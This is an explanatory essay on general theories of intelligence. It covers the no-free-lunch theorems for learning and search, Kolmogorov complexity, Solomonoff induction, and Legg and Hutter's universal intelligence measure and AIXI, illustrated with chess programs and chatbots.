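# General Theories of Intelligence and the No-Free-Lunch Argument

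## The questions a theory of intelligence must answer

A general theory of intelligence tries to explain what intelligence is in any person, animal or machine that might have it, and why competence in one task often goes with competence in others. Several such theories disagree, and some critics doubt that any can succeed. These critics cite the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that all learning or search methods perform equally well on a uniform average over all possible problems.

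A chess program can beat every living player but do nothing else, while a person who loses to it can learn thousands of other things. IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and chess software has improved greatly since. The Polish news item *30-letni Pentium Pro dzięki nowemu oprogramowaniu mógłby dziś rozgromić Kasparowa i Carlsena*, from GRYOnline.pl, describes how a researcher at the AI company Anthropic ran a modern chess program on a 1995 computer and beat an older program running on a present-day PC. The site concludes that the old computer could now crush both Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, though the test only matched one program against another.

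The AI researcher François Chollet writes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that neither the chess computer Deep Blue nor what its builders had learned carried over to anything except similar board games. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had reworked it. Magnus Carlsen has done something close to what they describe for Kasparov. According to El Periódico's *Magnus Carlsen reúne tres de las cuatro coronas mundiales de ajedrez* (2026), he won the world title in freestyle chess, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces and so makes memorised openings of little use.

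Chatbots show the reverse pattern, with broad abilities but weak chess. In July 2025 Carlsen also played ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, and won without losing a piece, while ChatGPT lost all its pawns. ChatGPT then estimated his strength at 1800 to 2000 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results; El Periódico gives his actual rating as 2839. In the tests of *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best language model, OpenAI's o3 on a low-effort setting, peaked at about 758, far below a human master. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are a poor guide to chatbots today. But the same kind of software could already translate, summarise and write computer code when it played this poorly. Strength at one game and breadth of ability can therefore occur separately.

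Which of these is the most intelligent depends partly on what one is measuring. If it is skill at chess, the chess program ranks first. If it is the ability to acquire skill, a beginner who improves quickly may rank above a program that never improves. Legg and Hutter raise the same problem with the example of a young child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes that any adult would avoid. They add that time also matters, because blind trial and error will solve many hard problems without much intelligence if given long enough.

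A theory must also specify which tasks it measures and how much each should count. A chess program does better than a person on a test of chess problems, but worse on a test of a thousand household and office jobs. Some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic, which people once regarded as hallmarks of human intelligence but which are trivial for a computer.

The hardest question is why competence in one task should be evidence of competence in another. In people, chess skill does seem to be evidence of a wider ability. Chollet's explanation is that nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn something else. The inference fails for the chess computer Deep Blue, because its engineers used their general ability to build it. A theory of intelligence therefore has to explain when skill at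 one task is evidence of ability at others.

### Tasks, environments and what carries over

A *task* is a problem with a way of scoring attempts at it. One example is telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, scored by the number of right answers.

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a rat or a program. Its *environment* is whatever it interacts with, and returns observations and rewards in response to its actions. Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads the two coins will show, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. Fair coins show one head half the time, and zero or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing "one" therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, twice as much as always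 guessing "zero" or "two". If each coin lands heads more than two-thirds of the time, "two" becomes the best guess, and a player who keeps track of the results will discover this.

Rewards make the framework very broad. An experimenter cannot explain a goal to a dog but can reward it for the right behaviour, and the same method works for a machine that understands no language. Any task fits the framework, with the attempt as the action and the score as the reward.

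*Generalisation* means performing well on cases not met during learning. A program that has learned from labelled pictures of cats and dogs generalises if it labels new pictures correctly. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position does not generalise, as Chollet points out, because no new position can turn up. His more demanding example of generalisation is a robot that can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. He also distinguishes cases that are new only to the system from cases that are new to its developers too. The distinction matters because developers who foresee a case can write the answer into the program, which then relies on their knowledge to handle it.

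*Transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance or learning in another. A Spanish speaker usually learns Italian faster than a Japanese speaker does. Transfer can also be harmful, as when a British driver in France looks the wrong way at a junction. It is easy to confuse with generalisation. The cat-and-dog program generalises if it labels new cats correctly, and shows transfer if its training also helps it learn to tell wolves from foxes with fewer examples.

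### Why data are never enough

Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. Legg and Hutter observe that the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers, for k = 1 to 4, but gives 58 as the fifth. The formula is the obvious rule, 2k, plus the expression 2(k − 1)(k − 2)(k − 3)(k − 4), which equals zero for the first four terms and 48 for the fifth. Changing the 2 at the front of that expression can make the fifth term any number. All these formulas fit the data perfectly, so one cannot choose between them from the data alone.

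Something other than the data has to determine the answer. One candidate is a *prior*, the weight a learner gives each possibility before seeing any data. Suppose the learner starts by treating the rule 2k as 99 times more likely than the longer formula. Both rules predict all four numbers, so seeing them leaves that ratio unchanged, and the learner answers 10 because of its prior. In Chollet's theory, the word also covers the knowledge a system starts with, such as chess knowledge that programmers have written into a machine.

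*Inductive bias* is the broader notion of the assumptions that make a learner prefer some predictions over others that fit its data equally well. These assumptions can be explicit weights, but they can also lie in the form of the model. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) gives the example of a model of the form y = Ax + B, whose predictions always fall on a straight line. If the true relationship is y = x², no amount of data will make such a model accurate. For example, the least-squares line fitted to the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) is y = 3x − 1. At x = 10 it predicts 29, but the true value is 100.

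The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner cannot predict anything without a bias, because past examples are always consistent with more than one prediction about a new case. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) reviews this argument and adds that at least one of the generalisations that fit the past examples gets every new case wrong. A learner biased towards that generalisation does no better than one that refuses to predict, and possibly worse. A learner therefore needs a bias that suits the problems it will meet.

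### Kolmogorov complexity

People who prefer 10 to 58 will usually say that the rule behind it is simpler. One way to make "simpler" exact is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Compare two strings of eighteen digits:

- 010101010101010101
- 011001011010110101

The upper string is "01" repeated nine times. The lower one, from *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), looks random, and a program that prints it may have to contain nearly the whole string. The difference is slight at this length but becomes enormous as strings grow. Writing "01" a million times gives two million digits, but the program needs only about twenty extra bits to state the number of repetitions. A random string of two million digits will almost certainly need a program about as long as itself,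 because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string.

The length of a program depends on the language it is in, so the definition has to fix a *reference machine*. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. In symbols,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

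where U is the reference machine, p is a program and l(p) is its length in bits. The choice of machine matters less than one might expect. To move to a different machine, one can put a translating program in front of the original program, which adds the same fixed number of bits whatever the string. Legg and Hutter expect this number to be small for any reasonable machine. The mathematician Paul Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, attaches a condition: the guarantee holds only for machines that are "optimal" in a technical sense. A machine that accepts a program only if someone has typed it twice in succession is still universal, yet it doubles the complexity of everything. And even where the guarantee holds, a constant that is negligible for a string of a million digits may swamp the comparison between two strings of eighteen.

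A more serious limitation is that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some number of bits far larger than the searching program's own length, say a trillion. But the searching program would itself be a description of that string far shorter than a trillion bits, which is a contradiction. One can approach the true value from above by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has printed the string. The estimate never rises and is eventually right, but Vitányi shows that there is no general way to tell when, because some shorter program may still be running.

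### Four meanings of "general"

"General intelligence" can mean at least four different things, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

General intelligence can mean being good at every possible task. Taken literally, this includes problems with no pattern at all, and this meaning is the closest to the no-free-lunch theorems. Chollet distinguishes it from what he calls universality, which covers any task that something could practically tackle within our universe. That set is much smaller because the universe has particular physical laws.

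General intelligence can mean being good at what people do. Discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually use this sense. Definitions of AGI vary, but the term most often refers to AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Such an ability falls far short of being good at everything. Few people can multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and people who easily solve two-dimensional packing puzzles cannot cope with four-dimensional ones.

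Generality can mean being able to learn many things. Ten thousand hand-written programs might together do most of what an adult does and still be unable to learn anything new, while a child can do few of those things but can learn most of them. Chollet uses "generality" to mean the ability to handle entirely new tasks, so long as they fall within human experience.

Finally, it can mean that scores rise and fall together. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. This correlation exists across a group of test-takers, not within one person's scores, and it doesn't imply that anyone is good at everything. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. Results in running, swimming and sit-ups would presumably correlate too, and one could call this a general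 fitness factor, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus.

### Four views of intelligence

Four views of intelligence lead to different answers to the questions about the chess program. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as expected reward summed over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more. Chollet defines it as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains relative to the prior knowledge and experience it uses. Psychologists in Spearman's tradition identify it with the general factor, *g*, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in scores on different mental tests. Others, including the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in *The Society of Mind* (1986), have seen it as a collection of abilities, each specialised for its own kind of problem.

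## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

General theories of intelligence assume that one learner can be better than another across a wide range of tasks. The no-free-lunch theorems describe conditions under which this is impossible. One theorem concerns learning, in which an algorithm (a step-by-step procedure, such as a computer program) receives some examples and predicts the rest. The other concerns search, in which an algorithm chooses which option to check next in order to find the best one it can, as when a delivery firm looks for the shortest route. Both results depend heavily on their assumptions, as an example with only three points shows.

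### Eight functions

Suppose each of three points, a, b and c, has the label 0 or 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to label them. Each way is a function, a rule that gives every point a label. It can be written as a string, so 011 means that a has the label 0 while b and c have the label 1. A learner sees the labels of a and b and has to predict the label of c.

If both labels are 1, only the functions 110 and 111 fit, and they give c different labels. A learner that predicts 1 is right if the function is 111 and wrong if it is 110, and the reverse is true for a learner that predicts 0. If the two functions count equally, each learner is right half the time. The same is true for every other pair of labels. The table compares a learner that predicts b's label for c with one that predicts the opposite label.

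| Labels of a, b, c | "c matches b" | "c differs from b" |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right |
| 010 | wrong | right |
| 011 | right | wrong |
| 100 | right | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right |
| 110 | wrong | right |
| 111 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right for four of the eight functions. A more elaborate learner would get the same score, because whichever two labels it sees, its prediction fits exactly one of the two remaining functions. Predicting by coin toss would also average four out of eight.

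The tie depends on scoring only the prediction for c. If a and b counted too, a learner that remembered their labels would get five-sixths of all labels right on average, while one that ignored them and tossed a coin for each point would get half. The theorem covers only c because it concerns generalisation, and recalling the labels of a and b takes only memory.

### The theorem for learning

The physicist and computer scientist Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general result. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simpler version. Let X be a finite set of points and Y a finite set of labels. A problem is any function f from X to Y. The learner A sees the correct labels of some training points, X_m, and guesses the labels of the remaining points, X_u. Its loss is the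 proportion of these guesses that are wrong:

L_A(f, X_m) = (number of points in X_u that A labels wrongly) / |X_u|,

where |X_u| is the number of points in X_u. The theorem is that the average loss over all functions from X to Y, with equal weight on each, is

(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

for every learner and every choice of training points. With two labels the average loss is 1/2. With ten labels, as in reading handwritten digits, it is 9/10, which is what random guessing achieves.

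The proof generalises the three-point case. For any fixed training labels and any unseen point x, the functions that fit the labels fall into families whose members differ only at x. Each family has |Y| members, one for each label that x could have. The learner has seen the same data whichever member is the true function, so it makes the same guess for the whole family. That guess is right for exactly one member and wrong for a fraction (|Y| − 1)/|Y| of the family. This holds for every family, every unseen point and every set of training labels, so it also holds on average. The amount of training data makes no difference, so when there are two possible labels, a learner that has seen 999 of 1,000 points labelled still has an even chance of getting the last one right.

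The website *No Free Lunch Theorems* lists three conditions of Wolpert's result: the labels contain no noise, the loss is the misclassification rate, and only points outside the training set count. The result also requires the finite sets and the equal weights.

One of Wolpert's examples concerns cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods. A researcher holds back part of the data, trains each method on the rest and keeps the method that best predicts the part held back. "Anti-cross-validation" keeps the method that predicts it worst. Each procedure is a rule for turning data into predictions, so the theorem applies to both, and they perform equally well when averaged over all functions. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) concedes that it is hard to imagine a scientist who would not prefer cross-validation. He concludes that this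 preference amounts to an assumption about which functions are likely, and that nobody has yet managed to state it mathematically.

The theorem is compatible with the guarantees of learning theory, although the two appear to conflict. A large body of work shows that, whatever the true function is, a learner with few possible rules and plenty of data will usually have a low error on new cases if it had a low error on the old ones. Suppose a learner has only one rule, "every label is 0", and sees 1,000 labels from a million points. If every function has equal weight, the chance that all 1,000 labels are 0 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The guarantee is correct because such misleading data almost never occur. If they do occur, the rule is still wrong on half of the unseen points on average. The guarantee limits how often a learner will meet misleading data, whereas Wolpert's theorem is about the error to expect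 given the data the learner actually has. Wolpert argues that one cannot get from the guarantee to that expected error without an assumption about which functions are likely, however large the set of points.

### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the corresponding theorem for search. Again, a function f gives each point in a finite set a value from a finite set. The algorithm chooses a point, evaluates f there, and uses all the points and values so far to choose the next point. It never visits the same point twice. Its score may depend only on the sequence of values it has found, for example on the lowest value.

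Let V(f, m, A) be the sequence of values that algorithm A finds in its first m visits on the function f, and let s be any way of scoring such a sequence. For any two algorithms A and B, any m and any score k,

Σ_f [s(V(f, m, A)) = k] = Σ_f [s(V(f, m, B)) = k],

where the sum covers all functions and each bracket counts as 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 if it is false. In other words, the number of functions on which A scores exactly k is the same as the number on which B does. So the two algorithms have the same average score, and also the same number of excellent, middling and terrible results. An algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill, and neither is better than choosing points at random.

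The eight functions illustrate this too. Suppose an algorithm is searching for a point with the label 1. If it visits a, b and c in order, it succeeds on the first visit for four of the functions, on the second for two, on the third for one, and never for 000. Another algorithm might start at b and use the label there to choose its next point. It would need a different number of visits for some functions, but the totals would still be four, two, one and one.

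Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives a formula for larger spaces. If n of the |X| points are equally good and the rest are worse, an algorithm needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) visits to find one of the good points. With 999 points, that is 500 visits if one point is best and 100 if nine are.

Wolpert and Macready's proof proceeds one point at a time. Among all functions that agree with the values found so far, each possible value occurs equally often at any unvisited point, so the choice of the next point makes no difference. The computer scientist Culberson reaches the same conclusion in *On the Futility of Blind Search* by imagining an adversary who supplies the values without deciding on a function in advance. Whenever the algorithm visits a new point, the adversary picks a value at random, so the sequence of values doesn't depend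 on the algorithm's choices. Once every point has a value, the adversary has picked one of all the possible functions, each with equal probability. Playing against this adversary is therefore the same as averaging over all functions.

Culberson compares this kind of search to a film scene in which a blind man keeps twisting a Rubik's cube and asking a friend whether he has solved it. Culberson also calculates how often such a search can succeed when the points are strings of n binary digits, each with a different value. Within t evaluations, an algorithm can find the best string for at most a fraction t/2ⁿ of the functions. With 100 digits and a million evaluations, this is less than one function in 10²⁴.

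But Culberson thinks that the theorem restricts algorithms much less than the standard conjectures of complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require. One of these conjectures is that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but no fast method of finding them. It applies even to an algorithm that can read a full description of the problem, such as a map of all the cities that a salesman has to visit, whereas the no-free-lunch theorem applies only to an algorithm that learns nothing except the values of the points it tries. Culberson also thinks that averaging over all functions gives the adversary far too much power. The theorem also ignores computing time, since it counts only visits to new points.

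The theorem requires that algorithms never revisit a point. An algorithm that only ever visits point a finds a 1 for only four of the eight functions, while any algorithm that visits all three points finds one for seven. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows more generally that algorithms that revisit points break the theorem's conditions. Wolpert and Macready acknowledge that many practical algorithms revisit points, and handle this by counting only visits to new ones.

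### When the search theorem holds

Search algorithms also tie when averaged over some smaller sets of functions. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that algorithms tie on a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives a function in the set. For example, 100, 010 and 001 form a closed set, because shuffling any of them gives one of the three. Removing 001 leaves a set that is not closed, and an algorithm that looks for the 1 at the third point first wastes a visit because neither remaining function has a 1 there.

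*Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why closure has this effect. Even if the algorithm is given the number of untested points that have each value, every arrangement of those values remains equally likely. For example, if it is given that exactly one of the three points has the value 1, each point is equally likely to be the one, so it makes no difference which point the algorithm tests first.

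The eight functions fall into four blocks, according to whether they contain zero, one, two or three 1s. Shuffling can turn a function into any other in its block but never into one outside it, so a set is closed only if it consists of whole blocks. The four blocks can be combined to make 15 of the 255 non-empty sets of functions, so about 6 per cent of the sets are closed.

The proportion falls extremely fast as the number of points grows. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, prove that the number of closed sets is

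2^C − 1, where C = (|X| + |Y| − 1)! / (|X|! (|Y| − 1)!)

is the number of blocks. With eight points and two labels there are nine blocks and 256 functions, so the proportion is (2⁹ − 1)/(2²⁵⁶ − 1), or about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵. (The paper prints a still smaller figure for this case, which does not follow from its own formula.)

This calculation assumes that every set of functions is equally likely to come up, but real problems do not arise that way. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge this and add a result that does not depend on choosing sets at random. Suppose that some points are neighbours, as places on a map are, and that the values of neighbours always differ by less than the largest difference between any two values in the whole set of functions. Then the set is not closed, because a shuffle could put the highest value next to the lowest. The set is also not closed if every function in it has fewer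 local minima (points lower than all their neighbours) than the most that shuffling could produce. In both cases some algorithms do better than others, but the proof does not identify them, so Igel and Toussaint call the result a "free appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

When functions are not all equally likely, search algorithms tie if and only if functions in the same block have the same probability, whatever the probabilities of the blocks themselves. Suppose, for example, that 100 is more likely than 001, which is in the same block. An algorithm that visits a, b and c in that order will then find the sequence 1, 0, 0 more often than one that visits them in reverse, so it will do better on a score that rewards only this sequence. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls the condition block uniformity, and Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality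 and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, identifies it as the assumption behind the claim that general intelligence is impossible. A probability distribution picked at random has zero probability of satisfying the condition.

It would be natural to conclude that some algorithm is bound to do well because the real distribution is almost certainly not block uniform. Wolpert objects that this fact alone does not favour any particular algorithm. If P(f) is the probability of each function, an algorithm's expected score is

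Σ_f P(f) × (expected score on f).

An algorithm has a high expected score if it scores well on the functions that are likely to occur in the world. Wolpert proves that the average of this expected score over all possible distributions P is the same for every algorithm. Nearly every distribution still favours some algorithms over others, but one has to know something about the distribution to tell which.

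Learning is sometimes possible even under block uniformity. Suppose the only possible functions are 000 and 111. Each is a whole block, so the set is closed, and all search algorithms tie. But a learner that sees one label knows the other two. This knowledge does not help search, because every point the algorithm could visit has the same value.

### Continuous domains

A straight line has infinitely many points, so one cannot list all the functions on it and give each the same weight. The nearest equivalent would be a distribution in which the value at one point gives no information about the value at any other, however close. Toussaint (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides, cites a 2008 paper in which Auger and Teytaud argue that no proper probability distribution over functions on a continuous domain has this property. If they are right, then under any proper distribution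 some algorithms do better than others. Toussaint, who says the mathematics is beyond his expertise, replies that whether the theorem holds depends on which distributions one regards as sound. He also thinks its main point still holds. If values are independent except at points very close together, an algorithm that avoids points near those it has already visited cannot do better than chance.

Methods that follow a slope downhill make a stronger assumption, that the function is smooth enough for its slope at one point to predict its values nearby. A function with independent values has no slope. Wolpert and Macready point out that computers store numbers in a limited number of bits, often 32 or 64, so every search on a digital computer takes place in a finite space. The original theorem therefore still applies to computing, despite the results for continuous domains.

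### Hume's problem and free lunches

Wolpert presents the theorems as a formal version of a problem that the philosopher David Hume raised in the eighteenth century. Any inference from past to future assumes that the future will resemble the past. The obvious evidence for this is that it always has, but relying on that evidence makes the same assumption again. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes this circularity and adds the philosopher Nelson Goodman's point that one must also choose the respects in which the future will resemble the past. For example, both 10 and 58 can follow 2, 4, 6, 8, because each continues a pattern that fits those numbers.

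Lattimore and Hutter point out that, under equal weights, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have usually been better so far, but Jones's will be better from now on in as many possible universes as Smith's will, even if Jones only searches at random.

The theorem does not strengthen Hume's argument. Hume argued that we have no non-circular reason to expect the future to resemble the past. To calculate that green is as likely as blue, one must also assume that every possible future has the same weight. Wolpert says that he uses the uniform average as a tool for proving results and does not recommend it as a description of the world.

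He has also long maintained that there are free lunches, as the title of his companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), indicates. One source is the way errors are scored. Suppose that the penalty is the square of the error and that a learner may answer ½ as well as 0 or 1. If the true label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the penalty for answering ½ is always ¼, while the average penalty for answering 0 or 1 is ½. The learner that answers ½ is therefore better even when all functions count equally, but only because it hedges, and it has learned nothing from the data.

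Another kind of free lunch occurs in coevolution, where an algorithm judges candidates by how they do against one another, as in a tournament. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists this alongside continuous spaces as a case in which extra structure makes some algorithms better than others. Two algorithms with the same average score can also differ. One may beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose on many, but only ever by a small margin. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid losing by a wide margin would have a reason to choose it. Wolpert speculates that a difference of this kind might eventually justify cross-validation, but he has no proof.

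In 2019 the philosopher Gerhard Schurz proposed an answer to Hume based on "meta-induction", which means predicting with whichever methods have predicted best so far. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, *Implications of no-free-lunch theorems* (2023), Wolpert replied that this is another free lunch and depends on correlations between the errors of different methods. He also objected to Schurz's preferred prior, which gives equal weight to each frequency of 1s in a string instead of to each string.

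These priors lead to very different predictions. There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits, and if each string is equally likely, the first nine digits give no information about the tenth. If instead each of the eleven possible frequencies of 1s, from zero to ten, is equally likely, each frequency has a probability of 1/11. The string of ten 1s is the only one with its frequency, so its probability is 1/11. Ten strings have a single 0, so each has a probability of 1/110. After nine 1s in a row, another 1 is therefore ten times as likely as a 0, so induction works under this prior.

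Wolpert objects that thousands of experiments in statistical physics contradict this prior. If each digit records whether a gas molecule is in the left or right half of a box, Schurz's prior makes it as likely that all the molecules are on the left as that they are evenly divided. In reality, gases spread out. This is good evidence against using the prior for gases, but it does not show that the prior is wrong for other subjects.

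## Intelligence as success across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as its score across all computable environments, with simple environments given more weight than complex ones. Because they don't weight every problem equally, as the no-free-lunch theorems do, some agents can score higher than others. The measure grew out of Marcus Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer could run.

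### From ten definitions to one

Legg and Hutter start with ten definitions of human intelligence that psychologists have proposed. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, emphasised good sense and the ability to adapt to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn called intelligence the capacity to learn or to profit by experience. Robert Sternberg defined it as skill in achieving whatever one wants in life within one's own culture.

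These definitions all describe someone dealing with an environment. They also imply a goal, because nobody can succeed or profit without one. Their emphasis on learning implies that the environment is partly unknown, since someone who already knew everything about it would have nothing to learn. Legg and Hutter combine these points by defining intelligence as how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

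Legg and Hutter chose the ten definitions because they saw a similar perspective in them, so the agreement is weak evidence of a consensus among psychologists. Other definitions list particular abilities. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter reply that such abilities matter because they help people achieve goals, and that a machine might achieve the same goals using abilities no human has.

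Legg and Hutter also reject definitions that refer to limited resources. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. Universal intelligence therefore ignores how much computing an agent needs. It also ignores how the agent works inside. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table, and argued that it would have no real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that a table could in principle score very highly on their measure, but they don't regard this as a problem, because they care that the machine can solve a huge range of problems.

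### The formula

The formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_{μ ∈ E} 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π),

where Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, stands for universal intelligence.

The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given all the observations, rewards and actions so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history. In the game with two fair coins, for instance, μ gives a reward a probability of ½ after the guess "one" and ¼ after the guess "two".

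V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many cycles are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every cycle, while another spends 80 cycles exploring, with an average reward of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles their totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up after 640 cycles and then stays ahead.

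The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying the value of a reward by 0.95 for each cycle of delay. But an agent with this discount rate has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead, and any such limit is too short for some tasks. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps V between 0 and 1. An environment can still offer most of its reward early to favor speed or late to favor patience.

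E is the set of all computable environments that satisfy this condition. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its probabilities. A fair coin is computable, although no program can predict how it will land. Without this restriction, a computer could not simulate every environment, and most environments would have little structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter point out that no law of standard physics is known to be incomputable. Even if one were, they argue, computable approximations would remain accurate in a great many situations.

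K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. The weights cannot all be equal because there are infinitely many environments. No valid program on the reference machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of the weights at or below 1.

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 2⁻³ = 1/8 and 2⁻⁵ = 1/32.

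| | Reward in the 3-bit environment | Reward in the 5-bit environment | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 ≈ 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.094 |

B earns more in total, 1.5 against 1.1, but A has the higher score because it does better in the simpler environment.

An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An environment with very complicated rules can still be trivially easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter use complexity because they want to reward agents that apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An agent that expects simple environments will do well on average if simple environments have the most weight.

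An intelligent agent can still fail in particular cases. In one example, someone lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by answering "yes". After twelve rounds an intelligent player will have learned this and will answer "yes" again, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive by luck. The measure can still rank the intelligent player higher because it averages over all environments, and in most of the simple ones a rule that has held for twelve rounds will continue to hold.

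### Solomonoff induction

The theory behind these weights comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting sequences. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) explains this method and argues that it essentially solves the problem of induction.

Imagine writing a program by tossing a coin for each bit and then running it on the reference machine. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. Any particular program of l(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−l(p)), so

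M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum covers every program whose output begins with x, except those that only add unused bits to a shorter one. To predict the next bit, one compares M for the two possible continuations. Suppose that x is 010101 and that only two programs fit it, one of 5 bits that continues with 0 and one of 8 bits that continues with 1. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so 0 is eight times as likely as 1 and has a probability of 8/9.

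The preference for short programs follows from treating all programs of the same length equally. Among all ten-bit programs, 64 consist of a given four-bit program followed by six unused bits, while only eight consist of a given seven-bit program followed by three. The shorter program therefore has eight times the share. Rathmanner and Hutter see this as a fundamental justification of Occam's razor. But the argument depends on choosing to count programs equally, and someone who counted sequences equally, as in the no-free-lunch theorems, would get no such preference.

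If some program prints the sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the method's total error has a limit:

Σ_t [1 − M(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})] ≤ K(x) ln 2.

Each term on the left is one minus the probability that M gave to the bit that came next. For an infinite sequence with a complexity of 100 bits, these terms sum to at most about 69. M can therefore give the correct bit a probability of ½ or less at most 138 times.

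The proof starts with the shortest program that prints the whole sequence x. This program contributes 2^(−K(x)) to M for every initial part of x, so M for an initial part is at least 2^(−K(x)). M for an initial part is also at most the product of the probabilities q that M gave to its successive symbols, so this product is at least 2^(−K(x)). Taking logarithms shows that the sum of −ln q is at most K(x) ln 2. Each error, 1 − q, is at most −ln q, so the sum of the errors is also at most K(x) ln 2. Solomonoff proved a similar bound for sequences with a random element, in which M's probabilities converge to the true ones.

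The method makes some odd predictions. After n 1s in a row, it gives a 0 a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), which is larger when n has a short description. It therefore gives a 0 a slightly higher probability after 1,000,000 1s than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by arguing that simple numbers are more likely to be significant in a world full of structure, and add that the probability is almost negligible in both cases. A more practical drawback is that no computer can calculate M exactly.

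### AIXI

Solomonoff's method only predicts, whereas AIXI also acts. In each cycle, AIXI gives every computable environment a weight that depends on its complexity and on how well it accounts for the history so far. It then works through all possible sequences of future actions, observations and rewards, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No agent can have a higher universal intelligence than AIXI. The score Υ(π) is π's expected reward in an environment drawn at random with the weights 2^(−K(μ)), and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise this quantity. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure is right, especially as Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering of agents that Hutter had constructed to match AIXI. They do cite other results in the measure's favour, including a proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance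 in any environment where a general agent can do so.

### The case for the measure

Universal intelligence applies to anything that can receive information and act on it. An IQ score ranks a person relative to other people, and a machine version would change whenever somebody built a better machine. For a fixed reference machine, Υ depends only on the agent. It also doesn't require anyone to choose a mix of verbal and logical questions, which would depend on the test designer's values and culture.

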